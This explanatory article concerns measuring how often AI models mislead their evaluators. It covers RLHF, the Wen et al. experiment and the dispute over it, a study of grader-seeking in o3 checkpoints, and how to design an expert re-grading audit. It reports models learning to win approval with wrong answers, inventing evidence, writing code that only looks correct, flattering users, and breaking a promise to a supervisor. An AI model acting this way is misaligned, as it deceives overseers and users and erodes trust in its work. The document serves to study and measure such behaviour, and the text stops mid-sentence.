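# Measuring how often deployed AI models mislead their evaluators: audits, disclosures and data access

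## What it means for a model to mislead its evaluators

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and then adjust it so that its answers suit its users. In much of this adjustment, people or other programs rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely.

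A model misleads its evaluators when they approve outputs that are wrong, whether or not it intends to mislead them. Evaluators who have only a few minutes to check an answer may approve it because it is right or because it looks right, and training on their approval rewards both kinds of answer. Researchers disagree about how often deployed models mislead evaluators and whether training on approval has made this more common.

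### How approval enters training

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, score highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting people's judgments, training a reward model to predict them, and training the AI model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

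Raters are people whom developers or their contractors pay to judge model outputs, usually under time pressure. A rater typically sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, though in some schemes the rater scores a single answer. The preference data consists of the stored choices and any information the developer keeps about the rater and the task.

Raters are too slow and expensive to judge every answer that a model produces in training. Developers therefore use the preference data to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts raters' judgments. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number, r(x, y). Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of the chat characters that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, give a standard formula. For each recorded pair, where y₁ is the answer that the rater chose and y₂ the one that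 lost, training reduces the quantity

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater would prefer the first answer. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of two gives about 88%. The reward model improves under this formula as it assigns higher probability to the choices raters made, so an answer's correctness matters only to the extent that raters noticed it.

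In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to favour the kinds of answers that scored well. Developers usually also penalize the language model for drifting far from its original version, because without that penalty language models often end up writing nonsense, as Casper and colleagues note.

The same survey cites a robotics experiment that illustrates this weakness. Researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using judgments from people who watched flat images of it. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object instead of towards the object, because the viewers could not tell the difference on a flat image. Nobody designed this behavior. It is an example of rater exploitation, which is a tendency, learned in training, to win approval through raters' blind spots instead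 of through better work.

Rater exploitation resembles a more familiar fault, in which a language model scores well with the reward model even though people can easily see that something is wrong. Version 12 of Meta's chat characters had this fault. In head-to-head comparisons on user traffic, the reward model scored V12's answers higher 70.7% of the time, while successful versions had stayed between 50% and 65%. Yet in a seven-day test on live users, depth of engagement fell by 2.9%, and V12 turned out to be overusing emoji. A developer can catch that kind of failure by asking people, but rater exploitation is harder to catch this way because the people the developer would ask have the blind spot that the model exploits.

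### Raters, automated graders and users

Human raters still help train current models. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. But approval now comes from several sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them.

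An automated grader is a language model that a developer has prompted or trained to label or score another model's outputs. It costs far less than a person but has blind spots, some inherited from the people who wrote its instructions and training data and others its own. Casper and colleagues collected experiments in which people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time, depending on the task. A model can win approval through a grader's blind spots as well as a person's, so "evaluator" covers any rater, user or automated grader that judges an output.

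Users show approval when they click a thumbs-up or leave a heart. Experience at Meta and OpenAI suggests that combining these clicks with raters' judgments would spoil any measurement, even though both come from people.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a heart ("Love") reaction, which about 0.1% of messages receive. They then trained versions of the chatbot with increasing weight on that prediction, alongside a helpfulness score learned from expert annotators. In a live test, the most heavily weighted version drew 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness score dropped by 16%. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, because people tend to leave a heart as a conversation ends and the model had learned this pattern. The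 heart-predicting reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

Nie and colleagues found the same habits in Meta's chat characters. Thumbs-up clicks cluster at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. Users seldom reward an early clarifying question, so a model trained on clicks tends to give a long answer when it should ask a question. The team kept annotators' preferences as the main reward and used predicted clicks only to help choose training examples.

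In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT whose training included a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Users in a small pre-release test had liked it, but some of the company's expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Its early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the shift worse.

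These cases affect how approvals should be counted. Raters answer a set question about every item in their queue, whereas users click a heart rarely and for their own reasons, so a message without a heart has not necessarily been judged a failure. The wording of the raters' question also matters. Meta's annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, so an annotator who ranked an engaging false answer above a dull true one would have done the job correctly.

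### Right or wrong, approved or rejected

To show that an evaluator approved a wrong answer, someone must first establish that the answer was wrong. They do this with a reference grade, which is the most reliable available verdict on an output. It comes from experts with ample time and tools, or from a decisive test such as running a program against a thorough set of checks. Comparing the reference grade with the evaluator's verdict places each output in one of four cells. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 outputs from an imaginary model.

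| | Evaluator approved | Evaluator rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong by the reference grade | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Right by the reference grade | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs, as judged by the reference grade, that the evaluator approved. In the top row, that is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this rate in a laboratory experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, where they called it the "human false positive rate".

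In the first column, 60 of the 900 outputs that the evaluator approved are wrong, or 6.7%. This figure is relevant to deciding whether to rely on approved answers, while the 60% is relevant to whether the evaluator can catch errors.

A short formula connects them. Let w be the share of all outputs that are wrong, f the false approval rate, and t the share of right outputs that the evaluator approves. Then

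share of approved outputs that are wrong = wf / ( wf + (1 − w)t ).

In the table, 10% of the model's outputs are wrong (w), and the evaluator approves 60% of the wrong outputs (f) and about 93% of the correct ones (t). If the evaluator stays the same but the model is given harder work and gets half of its outputs wrong, the share of approved outputs that are wrong rises from 6.7% to 39%, even though the false approval rate is still 60%.

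The two numbers can move in opposite directions. Suppose the next version of the imaginary model is wrong only 50 times in 1,000, and the evaluator approves 40 of the wrong outputs and 860 of the 950 right ones. The share of approved outputs that are wrong falls to 4.4%, while the false approval rate rises to 80%. Someone could use the first figure to report that the model had become more trustworthy, or the second to report that its errors had become harder to spot, and both figures would be correct.

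The false approval rate means little without the approval rate for right answers, because an evaluator who rejects everything has a false approval rate of zero. Preference data do not fit the table directly, because a rater who picks the better of two wrong answers has not approved either one. For many chatbot requests, such as companionship or a birthday poem, "wrong" has no clear meaning.

The reference grade can also be wrong. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. If the experts and the rater both miss an error, the answer is recorded as correct and correctly approved. The most convincing errors are the most likely to be missed this way, so a measured false approval rate is probably too low.

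### Three separate questions

The error rate of deployed models' outputs measures accuracy, and calculating it requires a reference grade but no evaluator. The imaginary model's error rate was 10%, then 5%.

The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator approves. Calculating it requires both the evaluator's verdict and a verdict on whether each output is correct. The rate is specific to the evaluator, the tasks and the time limit, so a figure for hurried raters does not apply to users or to an automated grader.

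A model exploits its raters only if training raised its false approval rate. This is by far the hardest of the three points to establish, because the rate can be high or rising for innocent reasons. The imaginary model, whose rate went from 60% to 80%, could have got there by fixing 30 of the 40 errors that the evaluator used to catch and 20 of the 60 that the evaluator used to miss. It would have fixed its obvious mistakes faster than its subtle ones, as one would hope of an improving model, without becoming any more persuasive. A fair test therefore has to compare similar errors before and after the training in question. Wen and colleagues, for instance, counted only the questions that both versions of their model got wrong.

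A model can pick up a misleading habit, such as a confident tone, from its original training text, before any rater has seen its work. Casper and colleagues noted in 2023 that sycophancy also occurs in models without RLHF, and that it was unclear how much RLHF causes it.

### Why the outputs of deployed models matter

Laboratory experiments can show that training on approval can produce the effect, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs in products. The Wen experiment used small models, with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the researchers chose two tasks whose answers a computer could check. A commercial model has to respond to whatever the public types, and its training combines many conflicting reward signals, some of which reward correctness directly. The effect could be weaker in commercial models, or stronger if a more capable model finds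 blind spots that a small one would miss.

Developers hold the records that could settle the matter, and they publish little about them. Anthropic's Opus 5 card has two sentences on crowd workers and no figures. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, confirms that the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and that OpenAI and its vendors create training data, in some cases with experienced professionals. It does not include the number of raters or any measure of their reliability. OpenAI also lists "our grading during reinforcement learning" as one of the areas where it made alignment improvements for GPT-6 Astra, so the company is evidently working on how it judges outputs in training.

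Four kinds of measurement could supply what is missing. In a re-grading audit, independent experts would grade a sample of real outputs, and auditors would compare the experts' grades with those of ordinary evaluators. Developers could publish statistics on their raters, such as how often they agree with one another and how often they pass checks with known answers. Successive models could answer the same past conversations, so that graders could see whether wrong answers get harder to catch with each release. Outside researchers could search the preference data for pairs in which a rater chose the wrong answer over the right one.

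## The laboratory experiment that supplies the measure, and the dispute over it

The false approval rate comes from an experiment that Wen and colleagues presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They trained two small language models to win approval and had people judge each model's answers from before and after the training. People approved wrong answers much more often after the training. Another group later re-ran part of the work and found that one of the models was rarely given the information it needed to answer correctly. Researchers disagree about whether the result applies to ordinary RLHF.

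### How the experiment worked

One task tested reading comprehension with QuALITY, a public dataset that pairs multiple-choice questions with passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two choices, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. Three to five people working without a time limit supplied the reference grade.

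The other task was programming, using algorithm problems from the APPS collection. The problems have an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

Each "before" model had 7 billion parameters and had already been trained to imitate example answers. The "after" model was the same model after reinforcement learning. For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of this kind of argument. The other was a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers.

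For programming, the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so it watched how its evaluators worked. They wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The team therefore rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in APPS. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as human verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

The reading evaluators were 35 native English speakers from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They could consult the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code. The team had tried out 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, and dropped the weakest, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. It also paid more for correct verdicts, so the evaluators had reason to look for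 errors.

The team sampled 250 questions for each task. Evaluators did not know which version had written an answer, and none saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the answer was right, and the team counted any rating above 50% as approval.

### What the evaluators approved

| Setup | Approval | Correctness | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
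| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | little change | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | −1.8 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | little change | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators' error rate is the share of all their verdicts that were wrong, whether they approved a wrong answer or rejected a right one. In the task-specific reading setup, this rate ended up above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

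Wen and colleagues' figures for the general reward model imply that almost all of the additional approval went to wrong answers. Approval rose by 9.4 points, correctness fell by 1.8 and evaluators' errors rose by 7.4. Together, these changes mean that outputs that were wrong and approved grew by 9.3 points as a share of all outputs, while outputs that were right and approved grew by 0.1.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors on the trained model, so a few gullible evaluators did not produce the result. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes on both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540), so lower effort does not explain the extra errors either.

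Evaluators' comments suggest how training changed the models. Both reading models invented evidence, but the untrained one's was sometimes nonsense, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained one stuck to its answer and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators stopped trying to follow it and relied on their own few tests, which the code passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its tidy layout made the mistake easy to find.

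The team also trained models with rewards for true correctness, and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the false approval rate rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the larger rise in false approvals.

An automatic detector would have made such studies cheaper. The team tried one that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model built to write sabotaged code, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model, so the team still needed human verdicts and reference grades.

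### Why only shared errors count

Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on questions that both versions got wrong, so that a model could not raise the rate just by fixing its obvious mistakes.

The restriction works especially well for the reading task. Each question had two choices, so if both versions were wrong, they had picked the same wrong answer and only their arguments differed. The restriction works less well for programming, where two programs can both fail even though one is nearly right and the other is far from it. An evaluator might have good reason to approve the nearly right one more often.

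The drawback is a smaller sample. The team deliberately drew 100 questions that both versions got right, 100 that both got wrong, and 50 that only one got right. It then reweighted the verdicts to estimate the overall rates. The false approval rate therefore rests on about 100 questions per setup. If each answer received one verdict, chance could move the difference by about 13 points in either direction. The rises of about 24 points in reading are well above that margin, but the 18-point rise in programming, which comes from only ten evaluators, is less certain.

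### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report on their attempt to build on the experiment. When they re-ran the reading task with the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The original team's starting model answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

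The code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. The three researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the question, and it classified 86–88% of them as insufficient. The reward model received only the question, the two choices and the argument, without the passage. Since the language model usually had no way to find the right answer and the reward model had no way to recognize it, training could teach the language model little besides how to argue persuasively.

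They then repaired the general-reward-model setup. Both models received the full passage, which required a newer language model, Llama 3.1, that can take in longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. (Their appendix describes the rise as 36% to 70%.)

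This is strong evidence that the original setup was a bad guide to what RLHF does when honest work can earn the reward. The evidence is limited, though, because the team repaired only one of the three setups, changed the base model, and did not repeat the human study. Each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days, and the team could afford only one run at a time on its academic budget.

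Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, entirely to the missing text, but one of their own tests casts doubt on that explanation. When they kept the new model and instructions but removed the text again, accuracy barely rose above chance, as they expected, yet the pattern did not return. Changing the model or the instructions was evidently enough to remove it, and they did not find out which change was responsible.

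More important for an audit, the repaired experiment measured accuracy and not the false approval rate. The model was right 72% of the time, which removes the evidence that training failed to make it more accurate. But nobody showed people the 28% of answers it got wrong, so it is still unknown whether training made the model's errors easier or harder to catch.

The criticism has weakened the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem statements and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model towards dense, unreadable programs. The critics did not re-run this setup, but they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The reward was also artificial because it depended only on passing two easy tests. A developer that runs thorough tests during training would reward far fewer programs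 that only look correct.

### The original team's reply

The original team disputes that these were bugs. According to Chandna and colleagues, the team regards the reward model's limited information as part of the design, because people who judge long documents in a hurry cannot check everything either. In a longer reply that accompanied an earlier version of the critique, the team said it had never prompted, trained or rewarded a model to deceive people. It argued that popular training software commonly shortens texts and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this, even if the leading laboratories have it. The team still described the effect as unintended but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

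The reply's defense of the reward model is reasonable, since few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, and a rater who cannot find the relevant paragraph is in much the same position as a grader that never received it. Its defense of the shortened passages is weaker, because the raters' time limit might explain why a grader misses the evidence, but not why the model being trained did not have it.

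The critics also object that the paper called its method standard and never mentioned the missing text. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs, without the passage. But it also leaves the passage out of the language model's inputs, even though that model received a shortened version, so a reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

Both sides accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and that people approved more of the trained models' wrong answers. The critics doubt the size of the effect and whether standard training produces it. The experiment is best read as a test of what happens when a model cannot do the task and its grader cannot check the answer. Both conditions may well hold for some requests to deployed models, such as a question about a document the model has only partly read, but the experiment does not measure how often.

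### Later experiments on nearby questions

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close to this measurement, some of them with much stronger models, but they measure other things.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of its answers received the evaluator's top rating, 48% more than before. In a test where the model advised shoppers, empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and "paltering" (misleading people with statements that are literally true) also became more common. Rater exploitation would make satisfaction and misleading language rise together, as they did here. But these are separate rates, and neither is the share of wrong answers that an evaluator approved.

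*RLHS* (2025) describes a small human study, also about shopping. In each scenario, ten people interacted with a model trained on immediate feedback and ten with a model trained on feedback given after a simulated look at the consequences. Participants rated the advice and later decided whether to keep or return what they had bought, which showed whether they regretted the purchase. This is a clever way to get a second judgment of the advice when no expert could say which purchase was right. However, the study compares two training methods with each other, not a model before and after either method.

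*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a large experiment on people that included stronger models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Extra training for persuasion raised a small open model's effect on people's attitudes from about 6 to 9 percentage points, making it at least as persuasive as the far larger GPT-4o. Reward-based training can therefore make a model more persuasive. However, the researchers trained for persuasion on purpose, and they measured changes in political attitudes, not whether people approved wrong answers.

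Other researchers have replaced the human evaluators with language models, which makes it practical to track the false approval rate throughout training. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), small models learned to answer school mathematics questions while an automated grader scored them. Once the rates had levelled off, the strongest grader was approving 47–54% of wrong answers and the others 76–99%. The strongest grader accepted one answer that correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

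A stricter grader teaches models fewer wrong answers but can also lead them to withhold correct ones. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that automated graders at their default setting rewarded wrong answers, and so taught models 7 to 19 of them per 100 training questions. A much stricter setting cut this to about one, but the models then withheld correct answers they could have given on 20 to 44 of every 100 new questions. An audit that published only the false approval rate would show a large improvement and miss the withheld answers.

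### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, provides evidence from a commercial training run. The researchers studied saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They wanted to know whether the model had developed what they call reward-seeking, which means acting on what it believes its grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or OpenAI.

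A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave identically while the two want the same thing. The researchers therefore set them at odds. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and papers in which, for example, the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If R₁ is how often the first copy uses double quotes and R₂ how often the second does, then

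gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. The logit scale keeps the measure sensitive when a behavior is very common or very rare.

The team applied this to four saved copies, three points of coding style and 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late in training, whether the rival was the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those rivals against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little.

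In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish the job. An early copy broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 24% if they described it as rewarding honesty. For the late copy, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap between the two conditions thus grew from about 0.7 in the early copy to about 4.2 in the late one, on the logit scale.

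The team tested the method on models whose loyalties it already knew, and the method mostly identified the right loyalty. On a basic set of Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in an ordinary open model and 86 in a version that another group had trained to cheat on tests. However, the o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the product people used had been trained further.

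Siding with a grader is different from fooling a person. No human judged the outputs in this experiment, so it has no false approval rate. A model that switches to double quotes to please a grader has misled nobody, and a reward-seeking model that believes its grader values honesty may behave honestly, as the 9% figure suggests. Conversely, the robotic hand that slid between the camera and the object deceived its viewers without any notion of a viewer. Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeking model with a flawed grader would pursue what looks correct over what is correct. That would give the model a reason to exploit raters, but how often it succeeded would still depend on its skill and on what the raters overlook.

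### Taking the design to deployed models

The effect sizes in the Wen experiment do not carry over to commercial products. They come from 7-billion-parameter models, a reading task with most of the text removed, and evaluators whose accuracy was close to chance before training began. A figure such as 65.1% also depends on the three-minute limit.

An auditor could still use the paired design. The auditor would give the same real requests to versions of a model from before and after its training on approval, and obtain a reference grade for every answer. Ordinary evaluators would then judge the answers without knowing which version wrote them. For the requests that both versions got wrong, the auditor would compare how often evaluators approved each version's answers. The auditor would also report how often they approved right answers, to show any rise in general persuasiveness or fall in general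 trust.

Wrong answers to real requests can't be paired as closely. Two wrong answers to an open question about tax or medication can differ in kind and severity, as with the programs, so experts would have to record how serious each error is and match answers on that. Shared errors would also be scarcer. Wen's team could fill half of its main sample with them because the reference grades already existed. If both versions of a commercial model fail on the same 5% of requests, an auditor who wants 100 shared errors needs about 2,000 requests and 4,000 expert grades. The auditor also needs the "before" version, which developers of commercial models rarely release.

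## How an expert re-grading audit would work, and what it would cost

An expert re-grading audit measures the false approval rate on answers a product has already given its users. Ordinary raters judge a sample of these answers quickly, and experts judge the same sample slowly.

Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) propose the same measure in *EnterpriseVal* for firms deciding whether to adopt an AI tool, and call it the "false acceptance rate". They did not measure it in their pilot at a global bank. They consider how often a reviewer notices an unsupported number in a fluent draft to be one of the least studied questions in the field.

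### Drawing the sample

The auditor first has to define which outputs the figure will describe, more precisely than "ChatGPT's answers". A usable definition specifies the model version, the dates, the languages, whether the unit is a single reply or a finished task, and the software around the model. Ali and colleagues treat the prompts, search tools and safety filters as part of the system under test, so a change to any of them calls for a new evaluation. The auditor should also publish the share of traffic that the definition leaves out, such as requests for birthday poems.

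A simple random sample represents this population fairly but contains few of the answers that could do the most harm. If a tenth of requests concern medicine, law or money, a sample of 2,000 includes only about 200 of them. The auditor can sample those fields more heavily and then weight each group by its share of real traffic:

false approval rate = Σ aₕbₕ / Σ aₕwₕ

Here aₕ is group h's share of traffic, wₕ is the share of the group's sampled outputs that were wrong, and bₕ is the share that were both wrong and approved.

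Suppose the auditor takes 1,000 outputs from the high-stakes tenth of traffic and 1,000 from the rest. Experts find 200 errors in the high-stakes group, of which raters approved 150, and 80 errors in the rest, of which raters approved 40. Pooling the counts suggests that raters approved 190 of 280 errors, or 68%. But the high-stakes group supplied half the sample and only a tenth of the traffic, so weighting each group by its share of traffic lowers the figure to 55%. Sampling high-stakes outputs more heavily gives more detail about them but makes the overall figure less precise, with a margin of error of about 9 points, compared with about 7 for a simple random sample of the same size.

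### Collecting two verdicts on each output

The auditor has to hire new raters to supply the ordinary verdict, because the raters who helped train the model saw only drafts from earlier versions of it, and never the released model's answers to users. The auditor also has to match the original rating conditions as closely as possible, with similar people, instructions, pay and time limits. If the developer won't disclose those conditions, the auditor can try several time limits and publish a rate for each.

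Pay affects how carefully raters check answers. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict on a reading answer and $1.50 for an incorrect one, and up to $9 for a correct and fully confident verdict on a program. Raters with no such bonus have less reason to search for errors, so an audit that pays for accuracy may find a lower false approval rate than there was in training. Training raters also often choose between two answers, where one can draw attention to a mistake in the other, while audit raters give a yes or no on a single answer.

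Ali and colleagues recommend that at least two practitioners set the reference grade for each output, without knowing where it came from, and that a third settle disagreements. The experts should not see the raters' verdicts either. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in its own method. Its labeling form showed people an automated grader's verdict, which tends to pull labels towards it.

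Hiding which model wrote an answer is harder. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study in which professionals compared models' work with that of human experts, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) removed model names from the files but left the style alone. They warned that graders might still recognize OpenAI's models by their em dashes and Claude by its use of the first person, and that Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Recognizing the model matters little in an audit of one model, but it could bias a comparison of several.

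Experts also need to work without AI help, because if they consult a model, the reference grade could miss the same errors the model does. Mercor, a company that hires specialists to train and test AI models, bans AI help in its *Business Domain Expert* posting for a study in which professionals grade models' work.

### How many outputs the auditor needs

Only wrong outputs count towards the false approval rate, so most of the expert grading goes into finding them. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, 2,000 outputs yield about 200 wrong ones. With n wrong outputs and a false approval rate of f, the 95% margin of error is

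1.96 × √( f(1 − f) / n ).

For a rate of 60% and 200 wrong outputs, this gives a margin of error of about 7 points, so the auditor could report a range of 53% to 67%. That is precise enough to tell whether raters miss most errors or only a few.

Comparing two models takes more. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂, the auditor needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

wrong outputs from each model. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a rise from 50% to 60%, n comes to 385. At a 10% error rate, that means sampling 3,850 outputs per model.

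An audit gets more expensive as models improve, because errors become rarer. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, the auditor needs about 10,000 outputs to get 200 errors.

These margins are accurate only if the verdicts are independent, and often they aren't. Several replies may come from one conversation, and one careless rater may judge a hundred outputs. Ali and colleagues handle a similar problem by treating all the graded items from one document as a cluster when they calculate margins. An auditor would cluster by conversation and by rater in the same way, which would usually make the margins somewhat wider than the formula gives.

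### When the experts are wrong

The experts' reliability depends on their sensitivity, the share of wrong outputs they mark as wrong, and their specificity, the share of right outputs they mark as right. Suppose their sensitivity is 90% and their specificity is 95%. Suppose also that the model's true error rate is 10%, and that raters approve 60% of wrong outputs and 95% of right ones.

| Per 1,000 outputs | True number | Marked wrong by experts | Of those, approved by raters |
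|---|---|---|---|
| Truly wrong | 100 | 90 | 54 |
| Truly right | 900 | 45 | 43 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 | 97 |

The error rate appears to be 13.5% instead of 10%, and the false approval rate appears to be 97 out of 135, or about 72%, instead of 60%. A third of the supposed errors are correct answers that raters were right to approve. An auditor who accepted the experts' verdicts without checking them would have blamed the raters, and perhaps the model's training, for a result partly caused by the experts' mistakes.

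Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the standard correction, which dates from 1978:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is 0.085 / 0.85, which gives back the true error rate of 10%.

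Correcting the false approval rate takes a related formula. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compared two ways of assessing a medical test when the reference test also makes mistakes. Put into the terms of an audit, the one that performed better is

f = ( B − (1 − Sp)A ) / ( E − (1 − Sp)N ),

where Sp is the experts' specificity, N is the number of outputs, A is the number that raters approved, E is the number that experts marked wrong, and B is the number in both groups. The formula subtracts the experts' expected false alarms from the top and the bottom. Raters approved 915 outputs in the example, so f = (97 − 46) / (135 − 50), or 60%. The experts' sensitivity drops out, because missed errors shrink both halves of the fraction in the same proportion.

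Both corrections need reliable figures for the experts' accuracy. Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, but the specificity figure came from only 32 uninfected people, and the corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 points. Small errors in the experts' specificity would also distort an audit's result. If the auditor in the example believed the specificity to be 97%, the formula would give a false approval rate of 66%, and at 93% it would give 50%. Estimating a specificity of 95% to within two points takes about 460 answers already known to be right.

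With too few such answers, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

The formula for the false approval rate also assumes that experts and raters make mistakes independently. Experts must be equally likely to misjudge a wrong answer whether raters approved or rejected it, and the same must hold for right answers. This assumption is doubtful, because a polished error can fool both groups. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that both methods they tested failed when the mistakes were correlated. The better method could also return values below 0% or above 100% when fewer than 10% of cases had the condition being tested for. An audit of a model that rarely gives wrong answers may well run into both problems.

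Errors that both raters and experts miss lower the measured rate, while experts' false alarms raise it. Suppose experts catch 38 of the 40 errors that raters rejected but only 52 of the 60 that raters approved. That alone would lower the measured rate from 60% to 58%. Adding the 45 false alarms would raise it to 70%. When errors are rare, false alarms are likely to be the larger problem.

Most of the false alarms can be removed by having a second expert regrade every output that the first marked wrong, and counting only outputs that both reject as errors. In the example, this lowers the measured false approval rate from 72% to 61%, and only 135 of every 1,000 outputs need regrading. The auditor should mix in some outputs that the first expert passed, so that the second can't guess the expected answer. Regrading works only if the two experts' false alarms are unrelated, and it misses 19 of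 every 100 real errors instead of 10.

A sensitivity of 90% may be optimistic for difficult work. In *VADE* (2026), a project that builds test tasks for AI agents from professional sources, two reviewers checked 186 finance tasks for substantive flaws. One found flaws in 14 tasks and the other in 5, with only 4 in common. If every flag was justified, the second reviewer missed 10 of the 15 flawed tasks the two found between them. Yet they agreed on 94.1% of tasks, because most had no flaw. Cohen's kappa is a better guide because it measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It was 0.40, on a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Publishing only the 94.1% would make the reference grades look far more reliable than they were.

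### Using automated graders to save on experts

An automated grader can judge a very large sample quickly and cheaply. In a test described by Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a testing firm sent 160,000 queries to an insurer's public chatbot on road safety and had language models judge nearly all the answers. The test took about 38 hours of the testers' time and 8 of the insurer's, plus less than £1,000 in fees for commercial models. But the testers found the automated grading unreliable without extra safeguards and used human annotators to check it.

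Prediction-powered inference is a way to use such a grader without relying on its accuracy. The grader judges every output, experts judge a random subset, and the auditor uses the subset to correct the grader's figure:

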